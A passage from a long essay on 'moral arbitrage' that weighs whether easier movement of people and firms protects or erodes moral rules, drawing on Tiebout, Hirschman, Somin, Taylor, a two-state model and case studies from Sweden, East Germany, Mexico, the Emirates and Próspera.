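Tiebout illustrates the sixth assumption with a beach. If 13,000 residents want 500 yards of beach between them, a town with 600 yards can't double its population and still give people the amount of beach they want, so newcomers have to find a similar town elsewhere. He adds that if lifeguards win higher wages, taxes rise in towns with beaches and residents who don't care about swimming move inland. The country ends up employing fewer lifeguards without anyone having to vote on how much a lifeguard is worth.

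For moral arbitrage, the fifth assumption matters most because it excludes spillovers, which Tiebout admits exist. His own town gains if its neighbour sprays its trees against Dutch elm disease, and loses if the neighbour's policing is poor. He says that large enough spillovers may require some form of integration, and gives the state police and the FBI as examples. So even in the founding model, moving does not deal with harm that crosses a border. A family can escape bad schools by moving to another town, but moving one town further from a laboratory would not protect it from a dangerous virus.

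The other assumptions are demanding too. Truman Bewley's *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures* (1981) derives the good result rigorously, but only under very special assumptions that make local public goods "essentially private". Policing fits that description if, for example, twice as many residents need twice as many officers, but a ban on child labour doesn't fit it well.

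Even so, people do shop around for local services. In *Exit Left* (2017), the political theorist Robert Taylor reviews decades of tests of the model. In an early one, Oates found that New Jersey towns that spent more on schools had higher house prices, as we would expect if buyers compare towns. Dozens of later studies had similar results. Caroline Hoxby found that pupils scored better in metropolitan areas with more school districts to choose from.

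Falling house prices can also let a government mistreat people without emptying the town. In *Absurdities of the Tiebout Model*, the economist Bryan Caplan quotes David Friedman's objection that land can't move. Suppose officials start taking an extra $1,000 a year from each household and pocket it. People leave and house prices fall. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a $20,000 drop in price makes up for the tax, so newcomers are willing to move in. The town stays full and the officials keep the money. The people who owned houses when the tax began have lost $20,000 each, whether they stayed or sold.

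Homeowners who foresee the loss can vote the officials out, but then their protection comes from elections, not mobility. Mobility protects tenants better, since they can leave without selling anything. The objection is about property taxes, and it applies less to a state that mistreats workers, because workers take their labour with them when they leave.

### Whether people can leave, and what they leave for

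Ilya Somin, a law professor, calls moving to a preferred government "voting with your feet" and thinks it has an advantage over voting in elections. In *Free to Move* (2020), he argues that a single vote almost never changes an election, so voters have little reason to learn about the issues. Someone choosing where to live, he says, gets what they choose, so they have a good reason to learn about it first.

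Somin also thinks that people who move do good without intending to. In *Is voting with your feet selfish?*, a post on Reason's law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he responds to the complaint that foot voting puts self-interest ahead of civic duty. He argues that state and local governments want movers because they bring tax revenue and investment. To attract them, governments have to offer cheaper housing, more jobs or better services, which also benefit existing residents.

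The obvious objection is that many people can't afford to move. Taylor reports that about half of American college graduates leave the state of their birth by the age of 30, compared with 27 percent of people who finished only high school and 17 percent of high school dropouts. The share of Americans who move each year has fallen from about 20 percent in the mid-1960s to a little over 11 percent. Hens and small children can't leave on their own, which is a major point in the opposing argument.

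Somin and Taylor both reply that governments created some of these barriers and could remove them. Somin blames zoning laws, which make housing expensive in places with good jobs, and licensing laws, which stop people from practising their trade in a new state. Taylor wants the government to pay for moves with vouchers that cover a van, flights and the deposit on a flat. He also wants people to be able to keep their welfare benefits when they move.

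Taylor's evidence for vouchers is mixed. In an American experiment in the 1990s, researchers chose public-housing residents at random and offered them counselling and a housing voucher to move to a less poor neighbourhood. Five years later, those offered the voucher had less obesity and better mental health than the others, but earned no more. Taylor suggests that they earned no more because the moves were within cities, while the better jobs were in other cities. That is plausible, but it means the experiment didn't test the kind of move he recommends.

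A voucher also doesn't help someone whom no other country will admit. Somin favours far more open borders partly for this reason. Taylor concedes that his argument loses most of its force at the national level, where leaving is too hard for nearly everyone except "wealthy individuals and multinationals". This concession is damaging because in much moral arbitrage a multinational is escaping a rule, and its workers usually can't follow it to a better country or move away to avoid the harm it causes.

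Even people who can move may do so for reasons other than a moral rule. Somin lists housing, jobs and services as the things that attract Americans, so a state with cheap houses could attract newcomers while neglecting its mines. Bundling, which Pollman thought held firms back, is a greater obstacle for people. A firm can move its data and leave its staff behind, but a family that moves to escape one law must also change its home, school and jobs. Competition for residents will push states to improve whatever most movers care about, and those movers may care little about a rule that protects a minority.

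Supporters can reply that not everyone has to move. A shop lowers its prices for all its customers because some of them would otherwise go elsewhere. In the same way, a state may reconsider a law if even a few families leave over it. This works if the state can't tell who is likely to leave. If it can, it may offer those people better terms and change nothing for everyone else.

### When protected people move too

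The two-state example can show how much the mobility of the protected people matters. As before, each state has an industry worth 10, a lax rule does harm of 4, and a share *s* of the industry moves to a state that goes lax alone. Now suppose the people the rule protects are also worth 10 to their state, and a share *r* of them leaves a lax state for a strict one.

If both states are strict, each gets 20. If both are lax, each gets 16, and nobody moves because there is nowhere better to go. If only one state goes lax, it gains industry but loses people and gets 16 + 6*s* − 10*r*, while its strict neighbour gets 20 − 10*s* + 10*r*.

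Undercutting a strict neighbour now pays only if

*s* > 2/3 + 5*r*/3

and a strict state gives way to a lax rival only if

*s* > 0.4 + *r*.

| Share of protected people who leave (*r*) | A state undercuts a strict neighbour if *s* is above | A strict state gives way to a lax rival if *s* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | Never | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | Never | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | Never | Never |

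"Never" means that *s* would have to be more than 1, which is impossible because a state can't lose more than all of its industry. If as few as a fifth of protected people would leave, no state gains by being the first to weaken its rule.

If the two groups are equally mobile, so that *r* equals *s*, neither happens. A strict state would give way only if *s* were greater than 0.4 + *s*, which is impossible. This holds whether a tenth or nine-tenths of each group would move. It also holds if the harm in a lax state shrinks as its victims leave, although the lax state then does somewhat better than the table shows.

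This is the best case for the argument, and it depends on a balance between the mobility of industry and that of protected people. If 30 percent of each would move, both states stay strict. If new technology then lets 80 percent of industry move, but still only 30 percent of people, a strict state will give way to a lax rival, since 0.8 is above 0.7. The overall increase in mobility has made the rule less secure.

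These results also depend heavily on the assumption that protected people are worth as much to the state as the industry. If they are worth only 1, then even with equal mobility a state undercuts its neighbour once *s* is above 0.8, and gives way to a lax rival once *s* is above about 0.44. The second figure is barely higher than when only the industry could move.

Some people cost a state more than they contribute, for example because they are ill or draw more in benefits than they pay in tax. When they move from a lax state to a strict one, the lax state saves money and the strict state pays. Taylor recognises this problem. A town that is generous to the poor will attract poor people and drive away rich ones, so he wants the national government to handle redistribution. If national taxes fund payments to poor people, local governments will have more reason to want them as residents. This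 remedy seems sound within a country, but nobody has the power to collect such a tax between countries.

Spillovers weaken the argument even more. Suppose, as in the earlier version of the example, that half of the harm crosses the border. When one state goes lax, people in the strict state suffer as much harm as people in the lax one. The people the rules protect have no reason to move, so *r* is zero however easy it is to move. A state gains by undercutting once a quarter of the industry would move. This is why Tiebout had to exclude spillovers.

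### Leaving as protection against power

Taylor is less interested in efficiency than in domination, an idea he takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. For Pettit, one person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity. A worker with a kind boss is still dominated if the boss could turn cruel and the worker would have to put up with it. Laws and elections can limit such power. Taylor argues that the ability to leave can limit it too, because a boss, husband or mayor who abuses people will then lose them.

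On this view the option of leaving protects even people who never use it, provided they have the means to leave. That condition separates Taylor from the libertarian philosophers Robert Nozick and Chandran Kukathas, who also imagined people moving freely between communities but required only that nobody stop a person from leaving. Taylor objects that Kukathas would allow a community to leave its children illiterate, and that an illiterate teenager without money has little chance of using the right to leave.

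East Germany is one of Taylor's examples. Its government knew that people would leave if they were free to go, and from 1961 it built the Berlin Wall to keep them in. It also sold some of them to West Germany, which paid for the release of about 33,000 people between 1963 and 1989 at set prices, such as 4,500 marks for a separated family member and 96,000 for a political prisoner. When Hungary let East Germans cross into Austria in 1989, the exodus deprived the state of workers and strengthened the protesters who stayed behind. The regime collapsed within months, though Taylor also credits the protests themselves and Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in the Soviet Union.

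The same history counts against the third step of the argument. East Germany valued its workers, but it kept them by locking them in for 28 years. A state that wants to keep people can treat them better or restrict their departure, and the second may be easier. So the argument holds only if someone can stop states from preventing people from leaving.

The US constitution protects people's freedom to move between states fairly well. In the Great Migration, about six million African Americans left the South between the 1910s and 1970. Taylor reports that some of the most intolerant southern cities and states responded by cracking down on lynching and improving black people's schools and property rights, because they wanted to keep cheap labour. But he acknowledges that legal oppression ended mainly because of court decisions, votes and legislation. The South began losing black workers in large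 numbers half a century before Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

### Evidence from Sweden and the United Arab Emirates

More than a million Swedes emigrated to the United States in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. In *Exit, Voice, and Political Change*, Karadja and Prawitz (2019) studied how this affected politics in the places the emigrants left. Simply comparing places with high and low emigration would not have isolated the effect, because poverty or bad government might have increased both emigration and unrest.

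Karadja and Prawitz used the weather instead. Severe frosts in the 1860s ruined harvests and started a first wave of emigration, which was larger where it was cheap to reach a port. Early emigrants then helped friends and relatives to follow, so places near a port that had a bad frost saw higher emigration for decades. They compared these places with others that had a different frost or distance to a port. The comparison isolates the effect of emigration on later politics if frost and distance together affected politics only through emigration.

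Places in Sweden with more emigration had more labour movement members, strikers and voters, and spent more on welfare. Uppsala University's *Emigration also affects those who stay behind* offers a possible explanation. Workers who could get a job in America through someone they knew could bargain better with Swedish employers, so they could take the risk of organising. This is close to what Taylor's theory predicts, and it gives the argument some support because the benefits went to people who stayed.

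However, Per Pettersson-Lidbom, an economist at Stockholm University, disputed this finding in a 2022 comment. He concluded that the results do not hold up with more suitable control variables, a valid method of measuring statistical uncertainty, and a better measure of emigration (Stockholm University, *Per Pettersson Lidbom publishes in Journal of Comments and Replications in Economics*, 2022). These objections concern the core of the analysis, so the study is suggestive at best.

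A reform in the United Arab Emirates tests a narrower claim more cleanly. Most workers there are migrants who need an employer to sponsor their visa. Before 2011, a migrant whose contract had ended generally needed the old employer's permission to take a new job in the country, and otherwise had to leave for at least six months. From January 2011, workers could change employers at the end of a contract without permission.

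In a 2016 article, the economists Suresh Naidu, Yaw Nyarko and Shing-Yi Wang used payroll records to compare workers whose contracts ended before and after the reform. They found that it raised earnings by about 10 percent for workers who reached the end of a contract. More workers changed employer, but firms also kept more of their workers, because fewer went home. Employers had evidently been paying less than they would have had to if workers could leave.

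This is only an analogy for moral arbitrage. The workers moved between employers in one country, so no states competed for them and no state changed its law in response to their leaving. The government gave them the right to move, and employers had to respect it. The study shows that the power to leave can improve the treatment of people with little other power, but not that governments would respond to departing residents as firms did to departing workers. A firm that loses its staff has to shut, while a government that loses some residents can carry on for a very long time.

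The reform improved the treatment of migrants already in the Emirates but hurt some people who were still abroad. Firms recruited fewer new migrants and paid them less. For people who were not recruited as a result, even a badly paid job in the Emirates might still have been an improvement.

### The archipelago

People may still disagree about which rules are good even when every state treats its residents well. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander (2014) imagines how they might live apart. A wizard discovers a new chain of islands and gives a ship to any group large enough to found a colony. Conservative Christians start one community, and radical libertarians start another. People who want to lose weight start one that bans leaving an open box of doughnuts in the staff room.

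Alexander is trying to solve a problem with the liberal rule that people may do what they like so long as they don't harm others. If "harm" means only violence and theft, the rule ignores real damage, such as the effect of cigarette advertising. But if it includes indirect damage to society, each side can use the rule to ban whatever the other side does, and they will argue about the evidence forever. On the islands nobody has to win the argument, because a community can ban cigarette advertising, or gay marriage, and people who object can live somewhere else.

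But Alexander gives the islands a central authority, UniGov, with an army and the power to tax. UniGov stops the islands from making war on each other. It also polices spillovers, such as one island's carbon emissions when they threaten the others. No island may broadcast its media into another that doesn't want it.

UniGov's most important job is to guarantee that people can leave. Anyone can walk into one of its embassies and get a free ticket out, and UniGov will destroy a community that tries to prevent this. Its own capital admits anyone who wants to come. Because children may not know they can leave, or may feel too guilty to try, every child has to take a class from a UniGov teacher about the other islands and how to reach them. UniGov also limits how communities may raise children.

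Some parents might practise a kind of arbitrage by moving to an island with high taxes and excellent schools, then going home to a low-tax island once their children have grown up. UniGov makes such people pay extra tax after they leave.

Alexander's fantasy shows how much authority the argument requires. If a thousand communities are each to have their own rules, someone has to decide what counts as a spillover, and that brings back much of the old disagreement. A person who thinks abortion is murder will not see it as another island's private business, just as Cohen's Americans would not overlook Murder Island. A free ticket from an embassy also doesn't help a fetus or a hen, because neither can choose to leave.

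In *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex*, a critic on the forum LessWrong asks who would control UniGov. The critic objects that the islanders pay taxes to a government in which they have no say, and that nobody has explained who chooses the teachers or writes the lessons. Commenters replied that Alexander meant the islands as a model for judging whether a real change moves in a good direction, not as a plan. That answers the complaint that there is no wizard, but not the question of control, which any real authority with those powers would also face.

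Alexander himself has doubts about this argument, because he sees little politically motivated movement between the fifty US states, even though their laws on taxes, guns and schools differ and anyone can rent a room in another state. Friends, jobs and houses keep people where they are, and he thinks those who leave a country are mostly very poor refugees or very rich people. He wrote this in 2014. Since 2022, large numbers of Americans have crossed state lines for abortions, so people do travel when a law affects them badly enough, but they mostly go for a few days and come home.

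### Small zones and the case of Próspera

There are no new islands to settle, so some people have tried to carve out space inside existing countries. In December 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published an essay on his website called *Let a thousand societies bloom*. It argues for letting many small communities try out their own cultures and rules, including in zones with some legal autonomy.

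A bad rule in a small zone hurts few people, and other places can copy a rule that works. A dissatisfied minority can also move to a zone without having to change the majority's mind.

In an earlier article, *Network sovereignties are at least four different concepts in one category*, Buterin explains how he thinks zones could come about. He notes that founders of new cities used to ask for as much independence as possible, but countries refused. He sees them becoming more pragmatic and asking only for the exemptions they need. He also thinks the internet makes it easier for people to move as a group. Each person can promise to go if enough others do, and the group can bargain with a host country or leave together if the country mistreats it. This would ease one of the main difficulties with leaving alone, which is losing one's friends.

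Buterin considers visa and immigration restrictions the most harmful kind of regulation in the world today, because citizens of rich countries can go almost anywhere while citizens of poor ones often can't. He proposes that a community with a good reputation negotiate a fixed number of places with a host government and choose who fills them.

Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, is the best-known test of a zone with its own rules. A private American-backed company runs it under a law that Honduras passed in 2013 to create semi-autonomous zones. Honduran criminal law still applies, but Próspera has its own commercial rules and arbitration centre. Residents sign a contract with the zone. Businesses can often choose to follow the regulations of an established foreign country, and in some cases they can buy liability insurance instead.

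The insurance option has merit because an insurer that has to pay for injuries has a reason to inspect clinics and charge careless ones more. But it pays only when a victim can show who caused the harm, so it may pay nothing for a side effect that appears fifteen years later or an injury to someone who never signed a contract. The menu of foreign laws undoes the bundling that holds firms back elsewhere, so a firm will tend to pick whichever set of laws restrains it least.

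Medical companies have been among the first to benefit. Buterin mentions Minicircle, a startup that sells a gene therapy in Próspera. American regulators have not approved the treatment, which adds DNA to a patient's cells so that they make more follistatin, a protein that promotes muscle growth. Customers have reportedly paid about $25,000 for it.

Like the Finns who fetched alcohol from Estonia, a customer who flies in for this treatment mostly risks their own health. That fits the claim that people who disagree can go elsewhere, but gives much less support to the claim that states compete to protect people. In 2025 Montana passed a law to license clinics that sell drugs that have passed only the first stage of human trials. If states start competing for these patients, they will do so by removing protections. Whether that reduces harm depends on whether the protections were worth having,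 and people's ability to travel doesn't show whether they were.

Próspera also affects people who did not choose it. People in the neighbouring village of Crawfish Rock have worried that they could lose their land to it, because the 2013 law allowed the government to expropriate property for such zones. The company has promised not to seek expropriation. Still, it is much harder for a villager to move away from Próspera than for a customer from California to decide not to go there.

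The zone's legal position has been precarious since April 2022, when the Honduran Congress voted unanimously to repeal the law that authorized it. In September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the zones had been unconstitutional from the start. Próspera maintains that treaties and the original law guarantee its rights for 50 years. At the end of 2025 it was still operating, and Congress had not restored the law.

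Its parent company had filed an international arbitration claim against Honduras in 2022 for about $10.8 billion, roughly two-thirds of the government's annual budget at the time. The case was still undecided at the end of 2025. Investors in a zone need some assurance that the next government won't abolish it, and Honduras had offered them one. But a country can hardly treat a zone as a small experiment if ending it could cost that much.

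## The argument that more mobility increases the harm

One argument against greater mobility is that some people can move more easily than others, as with Próspera's customers and the villagers next door. Two others would hold even if everyone could move equally easily. Some harms reach people wherever they live, and people who can leave a badly run state have less reason to stay and reform it.

### Unequal mobility

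The argument from inequality has four steps:

1. A moral rule usually restrains one party in order to protect another.
2. Freer trade, better transport and faster payments make moving much cheaper for the restrained party, and only a little cheaper for the protected party.
3. A state that sets a rule gives extra weight to whoever might leave.
4. So greater mobility tends to weaken the rule.

In the two-state example, suppose a tenth of the protected people would leave a lax state for a strict one. If 30 percent of the industry would move, both states stay strict. At 60 percent, they stay strict only while each trusts the other to do the same. At 90 percent, each gains by undercutting the other, and both end up with 16 a year instead of the 20 they could have had.

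Equal mobility would have prevented this, but those whom the rules protect rarely become as mobile as firms. A child goes where her parents take her, so cheaper flights make it easier for them to take her abroad for genital cutting but don't help her escape it. Farm animals likewise go where their owners take them. Patients may be too ill to travel, and many women who live under abortion bans can't afford to.

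A healthy adult still needs a country that will let her in, because international law gives her a right to leave her own country but no general right to enter another. The owner of a clothing factory can send money, machines and managers to almost any country that wants the jobs, but a seamstress in the factory may not be able to get a visa for any country with a stricter fire rule. Governments admit people with money or scarce skills more readily, and some sell residence permits to investors.

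Mobile people can also gain power over policy by threatening to leave, while other citizens who dislike a policy have only their votes. *The Right of Exit* (Sam, 2021) imagines a future American president who wins an election, raises taxes on the rich and tightens environmental rules. A group of Texan oil tycoons then announces that it will give up its citizenship. If the tycoons go, the country loses their taxes, their capital and what it spent on educating them. The president suspects them of trying to blackmail the government into dropping policies that most voters wanted.

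In 2017, the political scientists William Roberts Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder gave the example of the Wallenberg family, which controlled about 40 percent of the Swedish stock market. Even Social Democratic governments kept taxes on invested capital low because they expected the family to move its money abroad otherwise.

But rich people seem to move less than they threaten to. The sociologist Cristobal Young and his colleagues found that American millionaires move between states less often than the general population, partly because they have families and business contacts where they live. *Tax Migration as Social Contagion* (2026), a paper on Scandinavian wealth taxes, warns against applying this finding to small, open countries. One reason it gives is that the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live. That helps explain why few rich Americans emigrate, but not why few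 move between states, since federal tax is the same in every state. The paper is just as critical of a Danish report that scaled up figures from Norway to predict how many rich people would leave Denmark.

Whether the rich move matters less for moral arbitrage, because their assets can move without them. A factory owner can keep living near the old factory and open the new one abroad.

Somin and Taylor would object that the way to fix unequal mobility is to make the less mobile party more mobile, with moving vouchers and more open borders. This would help the seamstress, but only if voters in rich countries agree to admit many more people. Until they do, anything that makes it cheaper to move factories widens the gap in mobility.

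The argument also assumes that the rule is worth keeping, which the one the Lovings escaped was not.

### Harm that nobody can move away from

Imagine a hundred states of equal size. Any person or firm can move between them at no cost. A laboratory wants to run an experiment that would be worth 5 to the state that hosts it. The experiment has a 1 percent chance of releasing a disease that would do harm of 100 in every state.

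Ninety-nine of the hundred states ban the experiment, and the laboratory moves to the one that permits it. The host state would gain 5 and bear an expected loss of 1, for an expected net gain of 4, but the hundred states together would gain 5 and bear an expected loss of 100.

Free movement doesn't help anyone else. People can live in whichever of the 99 strict states they prefer, but they face the same 1 percent risk in all of them. Residents of the permissive state could leave in protest, but they would give up their homes without becoming any safer. If the disease did escape, free movement would help spread it.

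The argument needs only three premises: some activities can harm people everywhere, such an activity can go ahead if even one state allows it, and easier movement helps the actor reach that state. Greater mobility then raises the risk, and no one can avoid it by moving.

The permissive state in this example is selfish, but well-meaning states can produce the same result. Suppose every state counts the harm to the whole world, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the experiment is safe. If the laboratory can't leave its home state, there is a 5 percent chance that it gets permission. If it can go anywhere, it needs only one of the hundred states to be wrong. When the states' mistakes are independent, the chance of that is

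1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

or more than 99 percent. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this kind of problem the "unilateralist's curse". Real states read the same evidence and copy each other, so their mistakes are not independent. But even if the hundred states made only ten independent judgments between them, the chance would be 40 percent.

Free movement is safe only once a central authority exists to police spillovers, which is why Alexander gave his islands one. A defender of mobility can rightly say that the real fault is the lack of a common rule, since if all hundred states banned the experiment, the laboratory would have nowhere to go and free movement would do no damage. But where there is no such authority, the cheaper it is to move a laboratory, the more likely it is to end up in a state that allows the experiment.

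The harder objection is that some experiments could benefit everyone. If the laboratory is working on a vaccine and 99 states have banned the work because they are too cautious, the permissive state benefits the whole world by allowing it. Mobility in effect lets the most permissive state decide for everyone, which helps in cases like this one but does harm when the stricter states are right.

States can correct a mistaken ban more easily than a mistaken permission. If all hundred wrongly ban the vaccine work, people may die in the meantime, but any state can lift its ban the next year. A disease that escapes from an experiment one state wrongly permitted may be impossible to contain. So the argument is strongest against activities that could do very large and permanent harm.

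Future people can't escape some harms by moving either. If a girl born from mitochondrial replacement later has children, they will inherit the donor's mitochondria. Wherever they live, they will have any fault in those mitochondria, as well as the benefit of being free of Leigh syndrome. Someone born in a polluted valley, by contrast, may be able to move away if they learn about the pollution. The argument therefore covers harms that people carry in their bodies or that last and spread, such as a changed climate, but not every harm to later generations.

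### Exit and voice

Hirschman (1970), in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, described two ways people respond when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. They can leave (exit), or they can stay and press for change (voice). He thought his fellow economists relied too much on exit. Milton Friedman, for example, wanted to give parents school vouchers to let them show their dissatisfaction by taking their children elsewhere. Hirschman replied that parents could express their views more directly by stating them.

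One of Hirschman's examples was the Nigerian railway, which kept running badly even as lorries took much of its business. The government covered its losses, so losing customers did the railway little damage. The customers with the most reason to complain had switched to lorries and stopped complaining. Public schools can decline in the same way if the parents who care most about them move their children to private ones. Hirschman wrote that voice is "fatally weakened" when an organisation's most valuable members leave.

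Hirschman argued against easy exit on the grounds that reform needs people who will complain and organise, and the people who are best at this are often also the most able to leave. If leaving gets easier, they go first, and those who remain find it harder to change anything. He also thought that letting a talented few rise out of a lower class could make the upper class more secure. In Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, upper-class families sometimes adopted promising children from lower classes, and the country had two centuries of stability.

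He also saw a use for exit. A complaint carries more weight if the person making it might leave, and loyalty can keep people long enough for them to try complaining before they go. On his view, voice works best when people can leave but don't do so at the first disappointment.

The effect of moral arbitrage on the rule at home depends on who leaves. In Cohen's example, New Yorkers got divorced in Mexico, which may have helped New York's restrictive divorce rule survive. Similarly, when a clothing factory owner moves abroad, the fire rule at home loses a determined opponent, although the owner's new workers may be less safe. If the workers who campaign for stricter rules leave instead, the rule loses its defenders.

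Clark, Golder and Golder built a mathematical model in which, by contrast, a government ignores complaints from people who can't leave, because it loses nothing by doing so. But they assume that people have already managed to organise, and Hirschman worried that easy exit makes this harder. People who can't leave can have power through numbers. For instance, protests have often followed rises in petrol prices, which most people can't avoid, even by moving.

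In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty as Federalism Strategies*, the law professor Ernest Young (2014) describes how exit and voice can help each other. For example, once Vermont allowed same-sex marriage, a couple in Pennsylvania could more credibly threaten to leave. Campaigners in Pennsylvania could also point to families in Vermont, which Young thinks persuades people better than an abstract proposal does. This second effect requires the two states to have different laws, but it doesn't require anyone to move.

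### East Germany

For most of its history, East Germany fitted Hirschman's original argument. The government expelled prominent critics, such as the singer Wolf Biermann in 1976, and people who might have led an opposition ended up in the West.

Exit and voice had earlier been alternatives, but in 1989 each encouraged the other, as Hirschman (1993) recounts in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*. The mass departures prompted more people to demonstrate for the right to leave, under the slogan "we want out". They also roused people who wanted to stay and reform the country, who answered "we're staying here".

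*A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* (2025) finds signs of the change several years earlier. In late 1983 the government gave in to foreign pressure and let an additional 65,200 people leave. The study compares crime before and after the reform in places with more and less emigration. At first, crime fell more where more people had left, as one would expect if the government was getting rid of troublemakers. Several years later, border-related political crimes, such as trying to cross illegally, rose sharply in the same places.

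How people got permission to leave helps explain the rise. Officials preferred to release people who seemed impossible to win back, so applicants proved their resolve by quitting their jobs, refusing to vote or breaking the law. When this worked, their neighbours learned to do the same. An internal government report estimated that each permitted exit produced one or two new applicants. This defiance was a form of voice, but people used it mostly to get out until the crisis of 1989 turned it into a movement for reform.

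### Emigration and land reform in Mexico

In *The Politics of Exit* (2026), the political scientist Emily Sellars examines Hirschman's argument with evidence from Mexico between 1917 and 2000 and from El Salvador between the 1960s and the 1980s. After the Mexican Revolution, villagers could petition the government for land from large estates. *Seminar Summary* (Frim-Abrams 2024), an account of a talk by Sellars, reports that the reform eventually transferred about half of Mexico's land to villages. But petitioning was dangerous, because landowners might attack villagers and officials might punish them while they waited for a decision.

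Villagers could also leave for the United States, and many did until the stock market crash of 1929 ended most of the migration. Sellars (2016) compared the progress of land reform in areas with high and low emigration before and after the crash, using a method that accounts for permanent differences between areas, such as better soil. Reform lagged in the high-emigration areas before 1929, but the pattern reversed after 1930.

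Sellars argues that emigration slowed reform because people who could leave were less willing to take risks for a petition that might fail. Those who couldn't leave then expected fewer neighbours to join them, so they held back too. In a summary of the book for the University of Oxford, she adds that officials and landowners often tolerated emigration because it weakened collective action, and that some landowners encouraged it to keep their land.

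The study is good evidence that exit can weaken voice, because an American crash, rather than Mexican village politics, cut off emigration. But the Depression also sent many migrants home. They may have pushed for land because they had come back with new experience or no job, so the effect of their return is hard to separate from the effect of closing the exit.

A broader study, *Emigration and Political Contestation*, uses data from 1960 to 2010 and finds that emigration reduces political violence, protests and strikes. But it also finds that emigration to democracies can increase peaceful protest in autocracies by spreading democratic ideas.

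These findings seem to conflict with the Swedish study, in which emigration strengthened the labour movement. The difference most plausibly depends on whether the powerful people in each place wanted the emigrants to stay. Swedish landowners needed workers and feared a shortage, while Mexican landowners wanted to keep their land and faced fewer petitioners when villagers left. In addition, a single Swedish worker could bargain by threatening to leave, but a Mexican land petition needed many villagers to hold out together.

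Imported ideas explain less in Sweden, where Karadja and Prawitz found that places with more emigration had no increase in membership of free churches or temperance lodges, two kinds of organisation with strong American influences. There may also be no conflict between the findings to explain, if Pettersson-Lidbom is right about the flaws in the Swedish study.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more hopeful. It says that governments worried about losing skilled workers can respond with reform or repression, and mostly choose reform. It also accepts that a regime can grow stronger when reformers leave, and that nobody has established how much emigration is too much.

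### Should states restrict exit?

If exit weakens reform, a government might try to keep people in. *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* cites data showing that 79 percent of autocracies restrict their citizens' foreign travel to some degree, compared with 4 percent of democracies. But Miller and Peters (2018) argue in *Restraining the huddled masses* that autocrats balance several motives in deciding whether to let people leave, because emigration can also make a regime more stable.

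The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 gives everyone "the right to leave any country, including his own". The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a binding treaty from 1966, repeats this right but lets states limit it by law where necessary to protect such things as public health, public morals or the rights of others. A state could try to use the exception for morals to stop a woman travelling for an abortion, but the UN committee that monitors the treaty says any limit must be proportionate.

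Some narrow limits on travel are easy to defend. English courts can make parents hand over a girl's passport if they might take her abroad for genital cutting. The order protects her from the people who control her movements.

A general ban on leaving is much harder to defend. Sellars's evidence doesn't support one, because an economic crisis in another country cut off emigration, and Mexican villagers had a legal procedure for demanding land. El Salvador had no such procedure, and people who organised there faced serious repression. A government that bans its people from leaving is likely to suppress their protests too.

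When a government leaves the border open, emigration can lead it to consider reforms at home, as happened in Sweden. Politicians there repeatedly proposed restrictions on emigration, and landowners complained of a labour shortage. The state appointed a commission to find ways to end the exodus, which published a 21-volume report in 1913. As Karadja and Prawitz recount, the commission recommended reforms that would make ordinary people want to stay.

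A tax on leaving is a milder restraint. When certain wealthy Americans give up their citizenship, the US government taxes them as if they had sold everything they own. Someone who bought shares for $2 million that are now worth $10 million owes tax on most of the $8 million gain. In *Emigration, Secession, and the Structure of International Taxation* (2023), Sam would go further and let a state that respects human rights tax the worldwide income of emigrants whose departure has unjustly caused it a great loss. The economist Jagdish Bhagwati developed this kind of tax in the 1970s for skilled workers who left poor countries.

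Sam would allow restrictions on leaving only as a last resort, if the tax failed. He expects states would rarely need them, because destination states would help collect the tax rather than lose the immigrants. Anna Stilz accepts continued taxation but generally rejects physical restrictions. Michael Blake argues that restrictions make would-be emigrants carry an unfair share of the burden of helping their country.

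Exit taxes can also trap people. Germany introduced a tax on emigrants' wealth in 1931 to stop money leaving during an economic crisis, and the Nazis later used it to rob Jews who were trying to escape. Exit taxes are also poorly suited to dealing with moral arbitrage, because they compensate the home state for lost revenue but do nothing for whoever the escaped rule protected. A laboratory that moved abroad to do dangerous research might pay almost nothing if it had few assets.

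### Restraining firms instead

Restraints on firms are easier to justify than restraints on people. Sam argues that a right to move property across borders should be no wider than the right to move one's own body. If a state may sometimes tax or restrict people who leave, it may tax or restrict capital at least as much. A company also has no life of its own to lead. A state's law creates its legal seat, and if the state refuses to recognise a move on paper, the owners and staff are still free to go wherever they like.

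The United States already does this for tax. If an American company moves its legal seat abroad by merging with a foreign one, but its old shareholders own at least 80 percent of the merged company, the government can still tax it as an American company. Companies with substantial business in the new country are exempt.

The distinction between people and firms is less clear for small businesses. A doctor who owns a clinic may be unable to earn a living abroad without its equipment, and a refugee may need savings to start again. A restraint on moving property should therefore let people keep enough to make their right to leave meaningful. Large companies can avoid such a restraint by leaving the old factory where it is and building the next one elsewhere. If a state makes it very hard to take capital out, investors may also not bring it in.

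### Which kinds of mobility the arguments condemn

According to the argument from unequal mobility, it is wrong to make it cheaper for firms to move money, production or legal seats when the workers, patients, children or animals a rule protects can't follow. The argument also supports more mobility for workers and patients, because their ability to leave makes the rule more secure.

If people cannot escape a harm by moving, that is a reason to restrict the movement of the dangerous activity that causes it, including the laboratory and its materials, no matter how freely everyone else can move. It is not a reason to stop the laboratory's staff from emigrating to do ordinary work.

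Hirschman's argument counts against leaving for people who would lead a reform if they stayed, mainly where the reform needs many supporters and those in power are glad to see such people go. They still have a right to leave. The stronger complaint is against governments and landowners who avoid answering critics by encouraging them to emigrate.

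## Rules that still bind actors who move

A state can let a firm leave and still make it follow a rule. It can tie the rule to something the firm can't easily take across the border, such as its customers or buildings, or it can remove whatever the firm would gain by leaving. Port inspections use the first method, since a ship has to dock somewhere to trade. So do laws that punish citizens for what they do abroad, since few people will give up their citizenship to escape them.

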